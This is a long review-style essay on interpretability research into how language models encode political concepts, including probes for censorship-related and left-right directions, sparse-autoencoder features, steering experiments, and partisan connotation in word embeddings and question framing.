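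For his tests of what models write, Frank had already paired prompts about Tiananmen with ones about the shootings at Kent State University, where National Guardsmen killed four students in 1970, and prompts about Xinjiang with ones about the internment of Japanese Americans. He did not use the prompts about other countries for these probes. Using them would test whether the probe responds to state violence anywhere, but a negative result would be ambiguous, because a model could represent what Beijing considers sensitive without putting Kent State in the same category.

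Researchers can also design controls around a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work. States from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. In one control, all the states at a position get the same random label, so only position predicts the label. In another, the researchers shuffle the real labels among states at the same position.

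They scored their probes by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so the probes were detecting more than position. Frank could run an equivalent control by shuffling the labels among prompts about China, but he would first need some China prompts that were not sensitive.

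### Categories that nobody labelled

A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem of badly chosen labels by using none. Researchers train it on millions of hidden states from one layer of a model. It has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of activations, a, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

a = max(0, Eh + b)

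ĥ = Wa

E, b and W contain numbers learned in training, and "max" replaces every negative result with 0. Each column of W is a direction that belongs to one feature, and the feature's activation is how much of that direction goes into the copy, ĥ. Training makes the following sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

The first part of the loss measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second part penalizes every activation, with weight β, which pushes most of the K activations to zero. Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

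A small invented example shows what the sparsity penalty does. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for religion, (0, 1) for buildings and (0.6, 0.8) for churches. Many combinations of these features reproduce the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) exactly. Using 1.2 of religion and 1.6 of buildings gives a penalty of 2.8β, while using 2 of churches gives a penalty of 2β. Mixtures of the two fall in between, so training favours using churches alone. The autoencoder then describes the hidden state with a single feature, but the religion feature stays at zero for a text about a church.

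After training, the features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a person, or more often another language model, what those texts have in common. Some features match categories that no researcher had listed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a political feature in Qwen3-8B, one of the models Frank had probed. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once, and trained it on 100 million pairs of hidden states from Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reserved some features for each model, so a feature reserved for Qwen could not help rebuild Llama's hidden states. The reserved features should capture what only one of the models represents.

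The features reserved for Qwen included one that the researchers call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. The researchers tested both with activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the hidden states while the model writes. Steering with the Qwen feature increased or reduced censorship and pro-government framing on sensitive Chinese topics. Adding the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority, but subtracting it produced nothing the researchers could interpret.

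The crosscoder had no list of sensitive prompts, so Frank's choice of controls cannot explain this feature. The feature also probably does more than detect China as a topic, because steering with it changed the attitude of the answers. Still, people and language models chose which of the crosscoder's 131,072 features to describe and test. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that reserving features in this way produced more false positives in artificial data. They accept this because, in a safety audit, they would rather check a false lead than miss a real difference.

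### How much an interpretable feature proves

A feature that activates on texts about religion may not show that the model has learned about religion, because a model that has learned nothing might yield such a feature too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting models. They also tried the models' original weights from before training.

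The researchers then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and tested the descriptions. In the main test, a language model read a description and some texts with marked tokens, and judged whether the feature had really been active on those tokens. In the largest model, the AUC scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. The test itself worked, because scores dropped almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

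An untrained model can do this well because it still uses the same row of its embedding table whenever "church" appears, and its random layers leave much of that pattern intact. A feature can then activate only on "church", and "the word church" will describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. A feature that activates on "church", "mosque" and "prayer" is therefore better evidence of a learned religious category than one that activates on "church" alone, even if both get the same interpretability score.

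Examining the texts that activate a feature also cannot show which texts it misses. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activated each feature, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. They tested an autoencoder with about a million features on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores activated on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (about 6 per cent) activated on half or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't explain these failures. Human judges compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate a feature with texts that did, and called 79 per cent of them indistinguishable, against 83 per cent for real activating texts.

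These figures may make the features look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues dropped features that were too rare to supply 15 examples or that stopped activating on shortened texts. This removed 79 per cent of the features in their million-feature autoencoders, and they say it may favour simple features. They also found that autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity.

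One known cause of the misses is feature absorption, the problem in the church example. A general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not activate when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does. Someone who monitored a "religion" feature could therefore miss the texts that activate a feature for churches, and a good score on the texts that did activate the "religion" feature would not reveal those misses.

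Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reconsider what features are. A topic model is an older statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of themes, such as 70 per cent finance and 30 per cent religion. Girrbach and Akata apply this idea to embeddings. They assume that a text's embedding is the sum of many small contributions, each pointing in the direction of a theme, plus random noise. They then derive the most probable amount of each theme, given the embedding.

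If the noise follows a normal distribution, the logarithm of the probability contains the squared difference between the embedding and its copy. If probability falls exponentially as the total amount of theme grows, the logarithm also contains a penalty proportional to that total. These two terms make up the sparse autoencoder's training objective given above. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes and that one should not expect a single feature to control the model's output. They cite earlier studies in which steering with features failed and linear probes detected concepts better than features did.

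The derivation gives a good reason to call features themes, but it doesn't rule out that they are also levers, meaning that adjusting them changes the model's output. It describes how embeddings might be put together, but not what a model's later layers do with them. The "CCP alignment" feature seems to be both a theme and a lever, but Jiralerspong and Bricken chose it as a striking case, so we can't use it to estimate how many other features would work as levers. A feature that is only a theme could still show that a model groups religious texts together.

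### A ladder of evidence

Frank proposes that any study claiming that a model encodes a concept should state how strong its evidence is. The first three levels of his scale apply to probes and, with some adjustment, to features:

| Level | What the researcher shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A probe splits the texts used to fit it | It may have memorised arbitrary labels |
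| Generalisation | It also works on a category left out of training | All the categories may share some other property, such as China |
| Causal effect | Changing the direction changes what the model writes, and changing unrelated directions does not | The direction may carry something other than its label |

His fourth level is to study the errors the model makes when the direction is removed. These errors can reveal what other information the direction carried, as they did when Qwen3-8B began to confuse Tiananmen with other historical events.

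The levels measure different things, so a study can have evidence at a higher level without having it at a lower one. Jiralerspong and Bricken have causal evidence for their feature, but steering does not measure how many relevant texts the feature misses. Frank has evidence at all four levels, but his direction may still represent China as a subject. Removing a direction of that kind could also change what a model writes about Tiananmen, so finding out which kind he has would still require testing harmless questions about China.

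## How do models encode the left-right dimension of political language?

Political scientists place American legislators on a scale from liberal to conservative by comparing how they vote. Researchers who study language models have borrowed that scale, which spares them from deciding who counts as left or right. Linear probes can predict a legislator's place on it quite accurately from a model's activations, and adding the direction a probe finds to those activations changes the slant of what the model writes. It is less clear that the direction represents ideology in general, because it has unexpected effects on some tasks and transfers poorly to many countries outside the United States.

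### Scores computed from votes

The scale, DW-NOMINATE, assumes that legislators who usually vote together have similar views. A program gives each legislator a position and adjusts all the positions until they reproduce the voting record as well as possible, using no information about parties or speeches. Two senators who agree on nearly every bill end up much closer together than two who rarely agree. The main dimension runs from −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative.

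Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for this dimension in Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used the scores of 552 politicians, the president and the members of Congress between 2019 and 2021. For each politician, they asked the model for a statement and started its answer with "In 2019 [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head before the model wrote any of the statement.

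Each model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the researchers trained 1,024 ridge probes per model, one for each head. They trained each probe on half of the politicians (276) and used it to predict the scores of the other half. Because a head's output has only 128 numbers, each probe had more examples than weights and, unlike Frank's probes, could not fit arbitrary labels.

The researchers then compared the probe's ranking of the unseen politicians with their ranking by real score. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

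| Rank correlation | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, best head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Politicians, 32 best heads averaged | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Politicians with shuffled scores, best head | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, 32 best heads averaged, no retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Shuffled scores should give a correlation of about zero. They gave about 0.15 because this figure is the highest that chance produced among 1,024 heads, but the correlation for the real scores is still far higher. Probes that can fit curves did about as well as the linear ones (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872), so a straight line seems to describe the property adequately.

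### Party, ideology or just a famous name?

A probe can achieve a high rank correlation while capturing little about ideology. Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, which is roughly true of this Congress. A probe that identified each politician's party, but ranked the members of each party at random, would score 0.75. The real probes did better, so they probably capture some differences within the parties too, but party could account for most of their success.

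Kim and colleagues also considered whether the models had simply memorised facts about each politician, since the prompts contain little besides a name. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking models to reverse the letters of a politician's name, a task with no political content. The best heads still scored 0.771 in Llama-2, 0.682 in Llama-3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 on the original prompt. The letter-reversal scores are close to the 0.75 that party alone would give, presumably because the models' training text often mentions these politicians along with their party.

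The news outlets in the table are a better test of generality. Kim and colleagues used 400 outlets rated from left to right by Ad Fontes Media, whose panels each have one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. Probes trained only on politicians ranked the outlets well, so the direction they found must represent more than a list of legislators. But an outlet's name can also reveal its side, so this is not yet evidence about political language.

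The researchers ran the probes on essays, token by token. In an essay by Mistral on abortion, a probe scored a passage about a woman's right to decide as liberal and a passage about ending a human life as conservative. The researchers chose such examples by eye and left a systematic test for later. Averaged over 90 essays per model, the probe scores for all three models were slightly conservative, whereas in a separate experiment GPT-4o rated all three models' unaltered texts as leaning liberal. The two experiments used different prompts, but a probe may rank passages correctly and still have a zero point that doesn't match the political centre.

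### What happens when the direction is added

Kim and colleagues then used activation steering to test whether the direction affects what a model writes. At every new token, they replaced the output x of each chosen head with

x + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the probe's list of weights, σ measures how much the head's output normally varies, and α sets the strength and direction of the push, with negative values towards the liberal side and positive values towards the conservative side. The three models wrote 1,134 short texts on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change, with α between −30 and 30. GPT-4o rated each text's slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 texts, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating of ten Americans, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents.

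The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna when the researchers changed at least 64 heads. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. Some of the texts were incoherent. With α at 20, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40 per cent of the texts made sense.

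Steering also worked on the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which promotes nuclear power. Congress passed the law after Llama-2's training ended, so the model could not have memorised positions on it from reports about the law. Given a list of facts about the law, Llama-2 supported it when steered in either direction, but for different reasons. When steered towards liberal views, it argued about communities harmed by pollution, and when steered towards conservative views, it argued about relying on Russia and China for energy.

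Some attention heads that predict ideology well have little influence on the text the model generates. Changing heads in layers 1 to 21 of Llama-2 shifted the text's slant (a correlation of 0.540), but changing heads in layers 22 to 32 had no measurable effect (−0.022). Yet one head in layer 26 predicts politicians' scores almost as well as the best head in the model. A good probe score therefore does not show that the model's answer depends on the information the probe detects.

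### Tweets instead of names

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on political language itself, arguing that a legislator's voting record does not reveal how partisans talk. She ran the text of 190,491 tweets, posted by members of Congress between 2016 and 2023, through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers. At every layer, a probe predicted the author's party from the hidden state.

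In layers 0 to 4, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It rose to 0.89 by layer 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and ended at 0.945. Tam concludes that the earliest layers capture little beyond superficial clues in the wording. But she probed only the hidden state of the last token, which at layer 0 contains no information about the rest of the tweet. The low early scores may only mean that information from the earlier tokens had not yet reached the last one. A probe that could read all the tokens might do much better in the same layers.

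Tam chose layer 18 for closer study because the direction is stable by then and enough layers follow for a change there to affect the output. The probe's AUC at that layer was 0.935 on held-out tweets.

The difference between the two parties' average hidden states had an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer, compared with the probe's 0.935. Both scores come from a single direction, and the probe's direction separates the parties better. The gap therefore does not show that partisanship occupies several dimensions, although Tam takes it as a sign that it does.

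An invented example with two numbers per hidden state shows how this can happen. Suppose the party averages differ by 2 in the first number, which has a standard deviation of 10 among tweets of the same party. In the second number, the averages differ by only 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the averages gives the direction (2, 1), which puts most weight on the noisier first number. If both numbers vary independently and follow normal distributions, scoring tweets along this direction gives an AUC of about 0.57. A trained probe would put almost all its weight on the second number and reach about 0.92.

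The gap in Llama therefore suggests that factors unrelated to party make tweets vary widely along the line between the two party averages. It does not show how many dimensions partisanship has.

### Could the probe be recognising authors?

Tam divided the tweets into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. She does not say whether she kept each author's tweets together. If she divided them at random, nearly every author would appear in both training and test data, since even 1,000 politicians would have written an average of 190 tweets each. The probe could then learn to recognise politicians by their home state, slogans or pet subjects and recall their party.

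Tam cites the "Happy Festivus" that Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets every December as an example of a tweet with no partisan signal. A probe trained on one year's greeting could classify the next year's correctly without any information about ideology. The 0.935 may therefore overestimate how well the probe would do on politicians it has not seen. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on politicians who were not in the training data, and Tam could do the same by putting all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set.

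The same problem affects Tam's comparison between the probe and the model's own answers. When she asked Llama directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. She argues that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. That may be true, but AUC and accuracy are different measures, and the probe had been trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets.

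Tam also trained sparse autoencoders to find out what the direction consists of. Her first autoencoders failed because more than 27,000 of their 32,768 features were active on an average hidden state. She then limited each hidden state to 64 active features. A probe that used only the resulting features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so the features preserved most of the information about party.

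Five of the ten features with the most weight in that probe matched recognisable party themes. One activated on attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and all 30 of the tweets that activated it most were Republican. Another activated on voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. The other five features were harder to interpret. One of them activated on angry rhetoric, and its top 30 tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

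These themes reveal another weakness of party labels. If Democrats tweet more about voting rights, a probe can predict the party from the subject, whatever the tweet's position on it. Comparing rival terms for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", would avoid this problem.

### Invented quotations

Tam steered the model at layer 18 by either removing the part of each hidden state along the partisan direction or pushing the hidden state towards one party by 15 to 30 per cent of its length. She tried this on 150 prompts about disputed issues and published the results for five of them.

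Three of the five completions changed roughly as expected. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of insurance for every American after a push to the left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. On a higher minimum wage, it cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute when pushed left and one by the libertarian Cato Institute when pushed right. It described Senator Bernie Sanders as a champion of the working class when pushed left and as a member of the radical left when pushed right.

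The other two examples are less convincing. The model produced text opposing the repeal of Obamacare under both pushes. The leftward push produced a warning against "packing" the Supreme Court, which means adding judges to change its majority. The rightward push produced an answer that described packing as a power grab by Trump and then defended its legality. Democrats have been the main supporters of enlarging the court, so these answers are closer to the opposite of what one would expect. Tam describes the effects as systematic but doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts showed them, so it is hard to tell how often steering works.

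Tam is most concerned about invented quotations. In the rightward Medicare answer, the model attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, a prediction that taxes would rise by 20 to 30 per cent. In the leftward Supreme Court answer, it quoted Barack Obama at a fundraiser. Tam could not trace the statements to either man. Readers may well believe such quotations, because the speaker is real and usually belongs to the party they would expect. But the model also invented an article by the commentator Jonathan Turley when Tam had removed the partisan direction, so steering cannot be the only cause of false attributions.

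Removing the direction did not make the answers neutral either. The Sanders answer became a plain description of his office, but the model now completed "Medicare for All would" with a complaint about government control of treatment. The Obamacare answer still leaned left. Tam suggests that the model's slant may be spread through its weights, that partisanship may have more dimensions than the probe found, or that later layers may restore what she removed. A general liberal slant could explain the Obamacare answer but not the Medicare one.

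Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts with no obvious political content. Asked where to move in the United States, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Tam saw no political change in its advice on cars or home energy.

### The same direction in other tasks

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) applied the method of Kim and colleagues to Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. It found that the direction does not predictably affect every task that involves ideology, as it should if it represented ideology in general.

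In one task, the models judged whether 240 statements on issues such as abortion and military aid leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 called most of them conservative when steered left and most of them liberal when steered right. It seemed to judge the statements from its new position, as a socialist might consider a centrist to be conservative. Qwen usually behaved the same way. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, calling more statements liberal when steered left. Steering can therefore change either the standpoint from which a model judges a text or the label it gives, and Zhang's results suggest that which one changes depends on the model.

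Simulated voting was harder to steer. Zhang asked the models how a liberal or a conservative would vote in a race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. For the liberal voter, all three models almost always chose Biden, however they were steered. For the conservative voter, Llama-3.1 responded as expected and Qwen hardly changed, while Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right.

Zhang suggests that models may represent voting separately from political language, or that post-training makes their answers on elections hard to change. A simpler explanation for the liberal voter result is that the prompt already stated the voter's politics, and a liberal would probably vote for Biden regardless of the model's own slant. This does not explain why Llama-2 moved in the wrong direction on the conservative voter.

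In a third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the statements in neutral language. After a leftward push, it added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement on transgender rights. After a rightward push, its rewrites became more conservative and sometimes incoherent. A slanted model could therefore give users partisan text as a neutral summary, and this matters more in practice than whether it can imitate a politician.

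### One axis or several?

A person or party can be left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which is usually described as far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. The researchers divided left and right into four dimensions: economic equality against markets, a global against a national outlook, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They had GPT-4o write opposing statements based on 970 news headlines, and looked for a direction matching each dimension in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

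Linear probes for the separate dimensions averaged 92 to 96 per cent accuracy at their best layers. A probe trained on a single left-right axis did about as well on statements similar to its training examples, but it became less accurate on statements from a political quiz and a survey about media bias, while the separate probes remained accurate. This is a good reason to prefer several dimensions, especially for text that differs from the training examples.

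Hu and colleagues also measured how closely the directions align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. In Llama-3-8B, the alignment between the directions for economic equality, a left-wing idea, and authority, a right-wing one, fell from 0.85 at layer 8 to −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that the later layers separate left-wing and right-wing concepts that the early layers do not clearly distinguish.

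This evidence is weaker because the method behind these figures finds the line along which paired statements differ most, whether or not the difference is political. In four of the eight models, it classified statements with less than 55 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The statements also cover different topics for each dimension, such as taxes for the economic one and guns for the civil one, so the dimensions' directions could differ even in a model with only one concept of left and right.

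Data from Congress can't easily settle the question. Americans' opinions on the economy, abortion and the environment tend to go together, which is partly why a single DW-NOMINATE score predicts a legislator's votes so well. Voters and parties that support both economic equality and strict authority would provide a better test, and they are more common in other countries.

### Outside the United States

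Kim and colleagues tested their American probes on 411 parties from other countries, using left-right scores from the Manifesto Project database. In Llama-2, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with these scores, well below the 0.870 for American politicians. The correlation was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom. These four countries mostly use English, so the model has probably seen far more text about their parties. Some other countries had negative correlations. The national figures are rough because few countries have many parties.

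Nourji tested whether the American probes failed because other countries' politics lie along a different direction. He trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004, whose scores were also computed from votes. The best heads reached only 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.667 in Llama-3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen-2.5. Knowing only whether each member was in the left or right half of the Parliament would give 0.75. The age of the data does not explain the low scores, because probes for members of Congress from the same period scored between 0.798 and 0.874. More likely, the models have little information about individual European politicians, in which case the low scores reflect the politicians' obscurity more than how the models represent ideology.

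Nourji also found that the same heads tend to be the most predictive for both Congress and the European Parliament. The rankings of heads for the two had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one ranking came from the letter-reversal task. Nourji takes this as support for a partly shared representation of ideology. But the two political prompts are worded almost identically, unlike the letter-reversal prompt, so the heads might rank alike because they process that wording in the same way. A fairer control would keep the political prompt but predict something unrelated to politics, such as each politician's age.

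A model's political leaning also varies with the language it is tested in. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers in all three model families, and English answers were among the furthest in that direction. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often did not follow the trend. In Turkish, the smaller Aya-Expanse model scored as right-wing and authoritarian.

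Some of these differences may reflect a model's poor command of a language. Aya-Expanse's developers do not list Slovenian among its supported languages, and about a quarter of the larger Aya model's answers in Persian were unusable. Gurgurov and colleagues also report steering answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, using the difference between the average head outputs for opposing views. The same kind of direction detected party poorly in Tam's tweets, so a direction can apparently steer answers even if it is a mediocre detector.

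### Training text and instructions

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), by Feng, Park and colleagues, is an early study of where a model's political slant comes from. They found that BERT models gave more conservative answers than GPT models. When they trained models further on partisan news and social media, the answers tended to move towards the political side of the new text. Such a shift can take little text. Hu and colleagues describe PoliTune, a 2024 project that used about 5,000 examples to turn identical models into left-leaning and right-leaning versions.

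Instructions can greatly change a model's political answers without any further training. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) tested seven commercial models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It used twelve system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) to assign the models different political views. The prompts explained about 88 per cent of the variation in economic answers and 93 per cent in answers about social values, while differences between models explained less than 3 per cent. A large effect was likely because the prompts covered views from across the political spectrum. But the small differences between models suggest that a model's default slant is a poor guide to how it will answer once an operator gives it a political role.

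Giving a model a political role changes how directions inside it relate to each other. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured where 9,493 common words lay on a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad one. Without a political role, a word's positions on the two directions were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" in the liberal role (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" in the conservative role (0.79).

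To connect this effect to partisan training text, the researchers trained small word2vec models on either liberal or conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one static embedding. The differences between the liberal and conservative word2vec models correlated with the differences between the two roles, at an average of 0.64 across eight chat models. A one-sentence instruction therefore partly reproduces the differences created by training separate models on partisan text.

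The effect is strongest at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and about half as large when averaged over the whole question. Even so, a researcher who finds a liberal–conservative direction in a model with no assigned role cannot assume that the direction will relate to other concepts in the same way when the model speaks as a partisan.

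## Do models separate what a contested word refers to from the side it signals?

A word's denotation is what it refers to, and its connotation is whatever else its use conveys, including the speaker's politics. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" refer to roughly the same people, but an American politician who says "illegal aliens" is more likely to be a Republican. Word vectors learned from context mix the two kinds of meaning. Webson, Chen and colleagues trained a network to separate them, with partial success (*Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, 2020). Newer chat models often change their answers when a question uses one side's vocabulary, so they respond to more than denotation. But this evidence comes from the models' outputs and doesn't show whether their hidden states separate the two kinds of meaning.

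### Why word context mixes the two

The logician Gottlob Frege drew a similar distinction in 1892, using pairs of sentences that are true in the same circumstances but differ in meaning. Webson and colleagues give the modern pair "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" and "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens". If the two terms refer to the same people, both sentences are true, but only the second could provoke disagreement.

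Word2vec learns a word's vector by using it to predict the words nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Suppose that politicians of both parties mention visas and employers when they discuss these migrants, but that Democrats also mention families and Republicans also mention crime. The two terms then share some neighbours because they refer to the same people, and differ in others because different politicians use them. Word2vec learns only from the neighbouring words, so it can't separate differences in who is speaking from differences in what a term refers to.

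In an invented example, each term has three numbers. The first two encode what it refers to and the third encodes the party that favours it:

- "undocumented workers": (3, 1, 1)
- "illegal aliens": (3, 1, −1)
- "death tax": (1, 3, −1)

Researchers usually compare such vectors by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. They multiply the vectors number by number, add the products and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The two migrant terms score 9/11, or 0.82, while "illegal aliens" and "death tax" score 7/11, or 0.64. If the parties' habits differed more, so that the third numbers became 2, −2 and −2, the two migrant terms would score only 0.43, while "illegal aliens" and "death tax" would score 0.71. "Illegal aliens" would then be closer to "death tax" than to the other name for the same people.

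In this example, removing the third number makes the migrant terms identical. Separating the two parts is harder in a trained vector, because both kinds of meaning are spread over hundreds of numbers.

Webson and colleagues found that vectors trained on speeches in the US Congress reflect both what a word refers to and which party favours it. The rival names "estate tax" and "death tax" had a similarity of 0.89. But for words where one party accounted for more than 70 per cent of uses, an average of 76 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours were words that the same party favoured. The researchers warn that a search engine built on such vectors could answer a query for "taxpayer-funded healthcare" with articles about "horror stories" as readily as with articles about affordable care.

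### Splitting a vector into two parts

The speeches dated from 1981 to 2011, and Webson and colleagues used the speaker's party as the label for connotation. To label denotation, they searched the speeches for bill titles and assumed that a speech naming a bill, and the three speeches after it, were about that bill. This gave 381,847 sentences on 1,029 bills, which they also sorted into 41 policy topics. They joined common phrases with underscores before training, so "death_tax" had its own vector, which it lacks in a model like RoBERTa.

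One network turned each original vector into a denotation vector, and another turned it into a connotation vector. Because the labels belonged to whole sentences, the researchers averaged the vectors of a sentence's words and gave the average to two probes. One probe guessed the topic and the other guessed the party. The denotation network was trained to make this sum small:

σ(error of the topic probe) + σ(distance of the party probe's guess from 50–50)

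The function σ maps each term to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers kept training the party probe to predict party as accurately as possible, so the network could lower the second term only by removing information about party. The connotation network had the same objective with topic and party swapped. Another network was trained to reconstruct the original vector from the two new ones. When the researchers left this network out, the new vectors kept little beyond what helped predict the labels.

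The party probe also had to be fairly complex. With a one-layer probe, training stopped early, and a four-layer probe could then recover the supposedly removed information as well as it could from unsplit vectors. If a linear probe doesn't detect partisanship, that is therefore weak evidence that the partisanship is gone.

For highly partisan words, the version trained on policy topics changed the ten nearest neighbours as follows:

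| Vectors | Neighbours on the same topic | Neighbours favoured by the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 76% |
| Denotation | 53% | 59% |
| Connotation | 7% | 98% |

The connotation vectors encode almost nothing but party. The denotation vectors improved less. If each party had the same number of words, vectors with no party information would give about 50 per cent in the last column, so 59 per cent suggests that some party information remained. The figure was 65 per cent for the version trained on individual bills. Training on congressional speeches without topic labels left the original figure unchanged.

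In the version with topic labels, the similarity between "estate tax" and "death tax" changed as hoped, rising from 0.89 to 0.97 in denotation and falling to 0.05 in connotation. The similarity between "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" did the opposite, falling from 0.81 to 0.72 in denotation and rising to 0.95 in connotation. In the version without topic labels, this second pair also changed as hoped, and the similarity between its connotation vectors fell to −0.33.

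Some of these failures may come from the test pairs, whose terms don't always refer to the same thing. A child can be an "illegal alien" without being a worker. Another pair, "waterboarding" and "interrogation", matches a practice with the category it belongs to. A perfect split should give such terms slightly different denotations, and the test would count that as a mistake.

Webson and colleagues also built a search engine for partisan news. With the original vectors, 57 per cent of the articles it returned for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation vectors, left and right were almost balanced. But on a sample of ten queries, the share of relevant articles among the top ten fell from 78 to 37 per cent. Returning more irrelevant articles might by itself make the results look more balanced, so removing partisanship may not explain all of the gain in diversity.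 The researchers had no topic labels for the news articles and expected such labels to help.

These findings all concern static embeddings. Webson and colleagues avoided hidden states because a single word's vector is hard to interpret once context has changed it. Probes do find a partisan direction in the hidden states of chat models, but this doesn't show that the models separate what a word refers to from the side it signals, because the direction can reflect what the parties talk about as well as the words they use for it.

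### Changing the words of a question

Researchers can test whether connotation affects a model by comparing its answers, without examining its internals. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions about ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Both questions in a pair were about the same policy, but one used one side's terms and the other used the opposing side's. The researchers scored each answer on a five-point scale of support for one side. If only the policy affected a model's answers, both answers in a pair would get the same score.

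On average, the scores for the two versions differed by 0.74 points, in the direction of the vocabulary used. Some answers switched sides altogether:

| Pairs in which the answer changed sides | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The closed models differed widely around their average. GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 per cent of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9 per cent. The 9.8 per cent figure is also uncertain, because three other language models judged the written answers. It could be anywhere from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent, depending on which judge one trusts.

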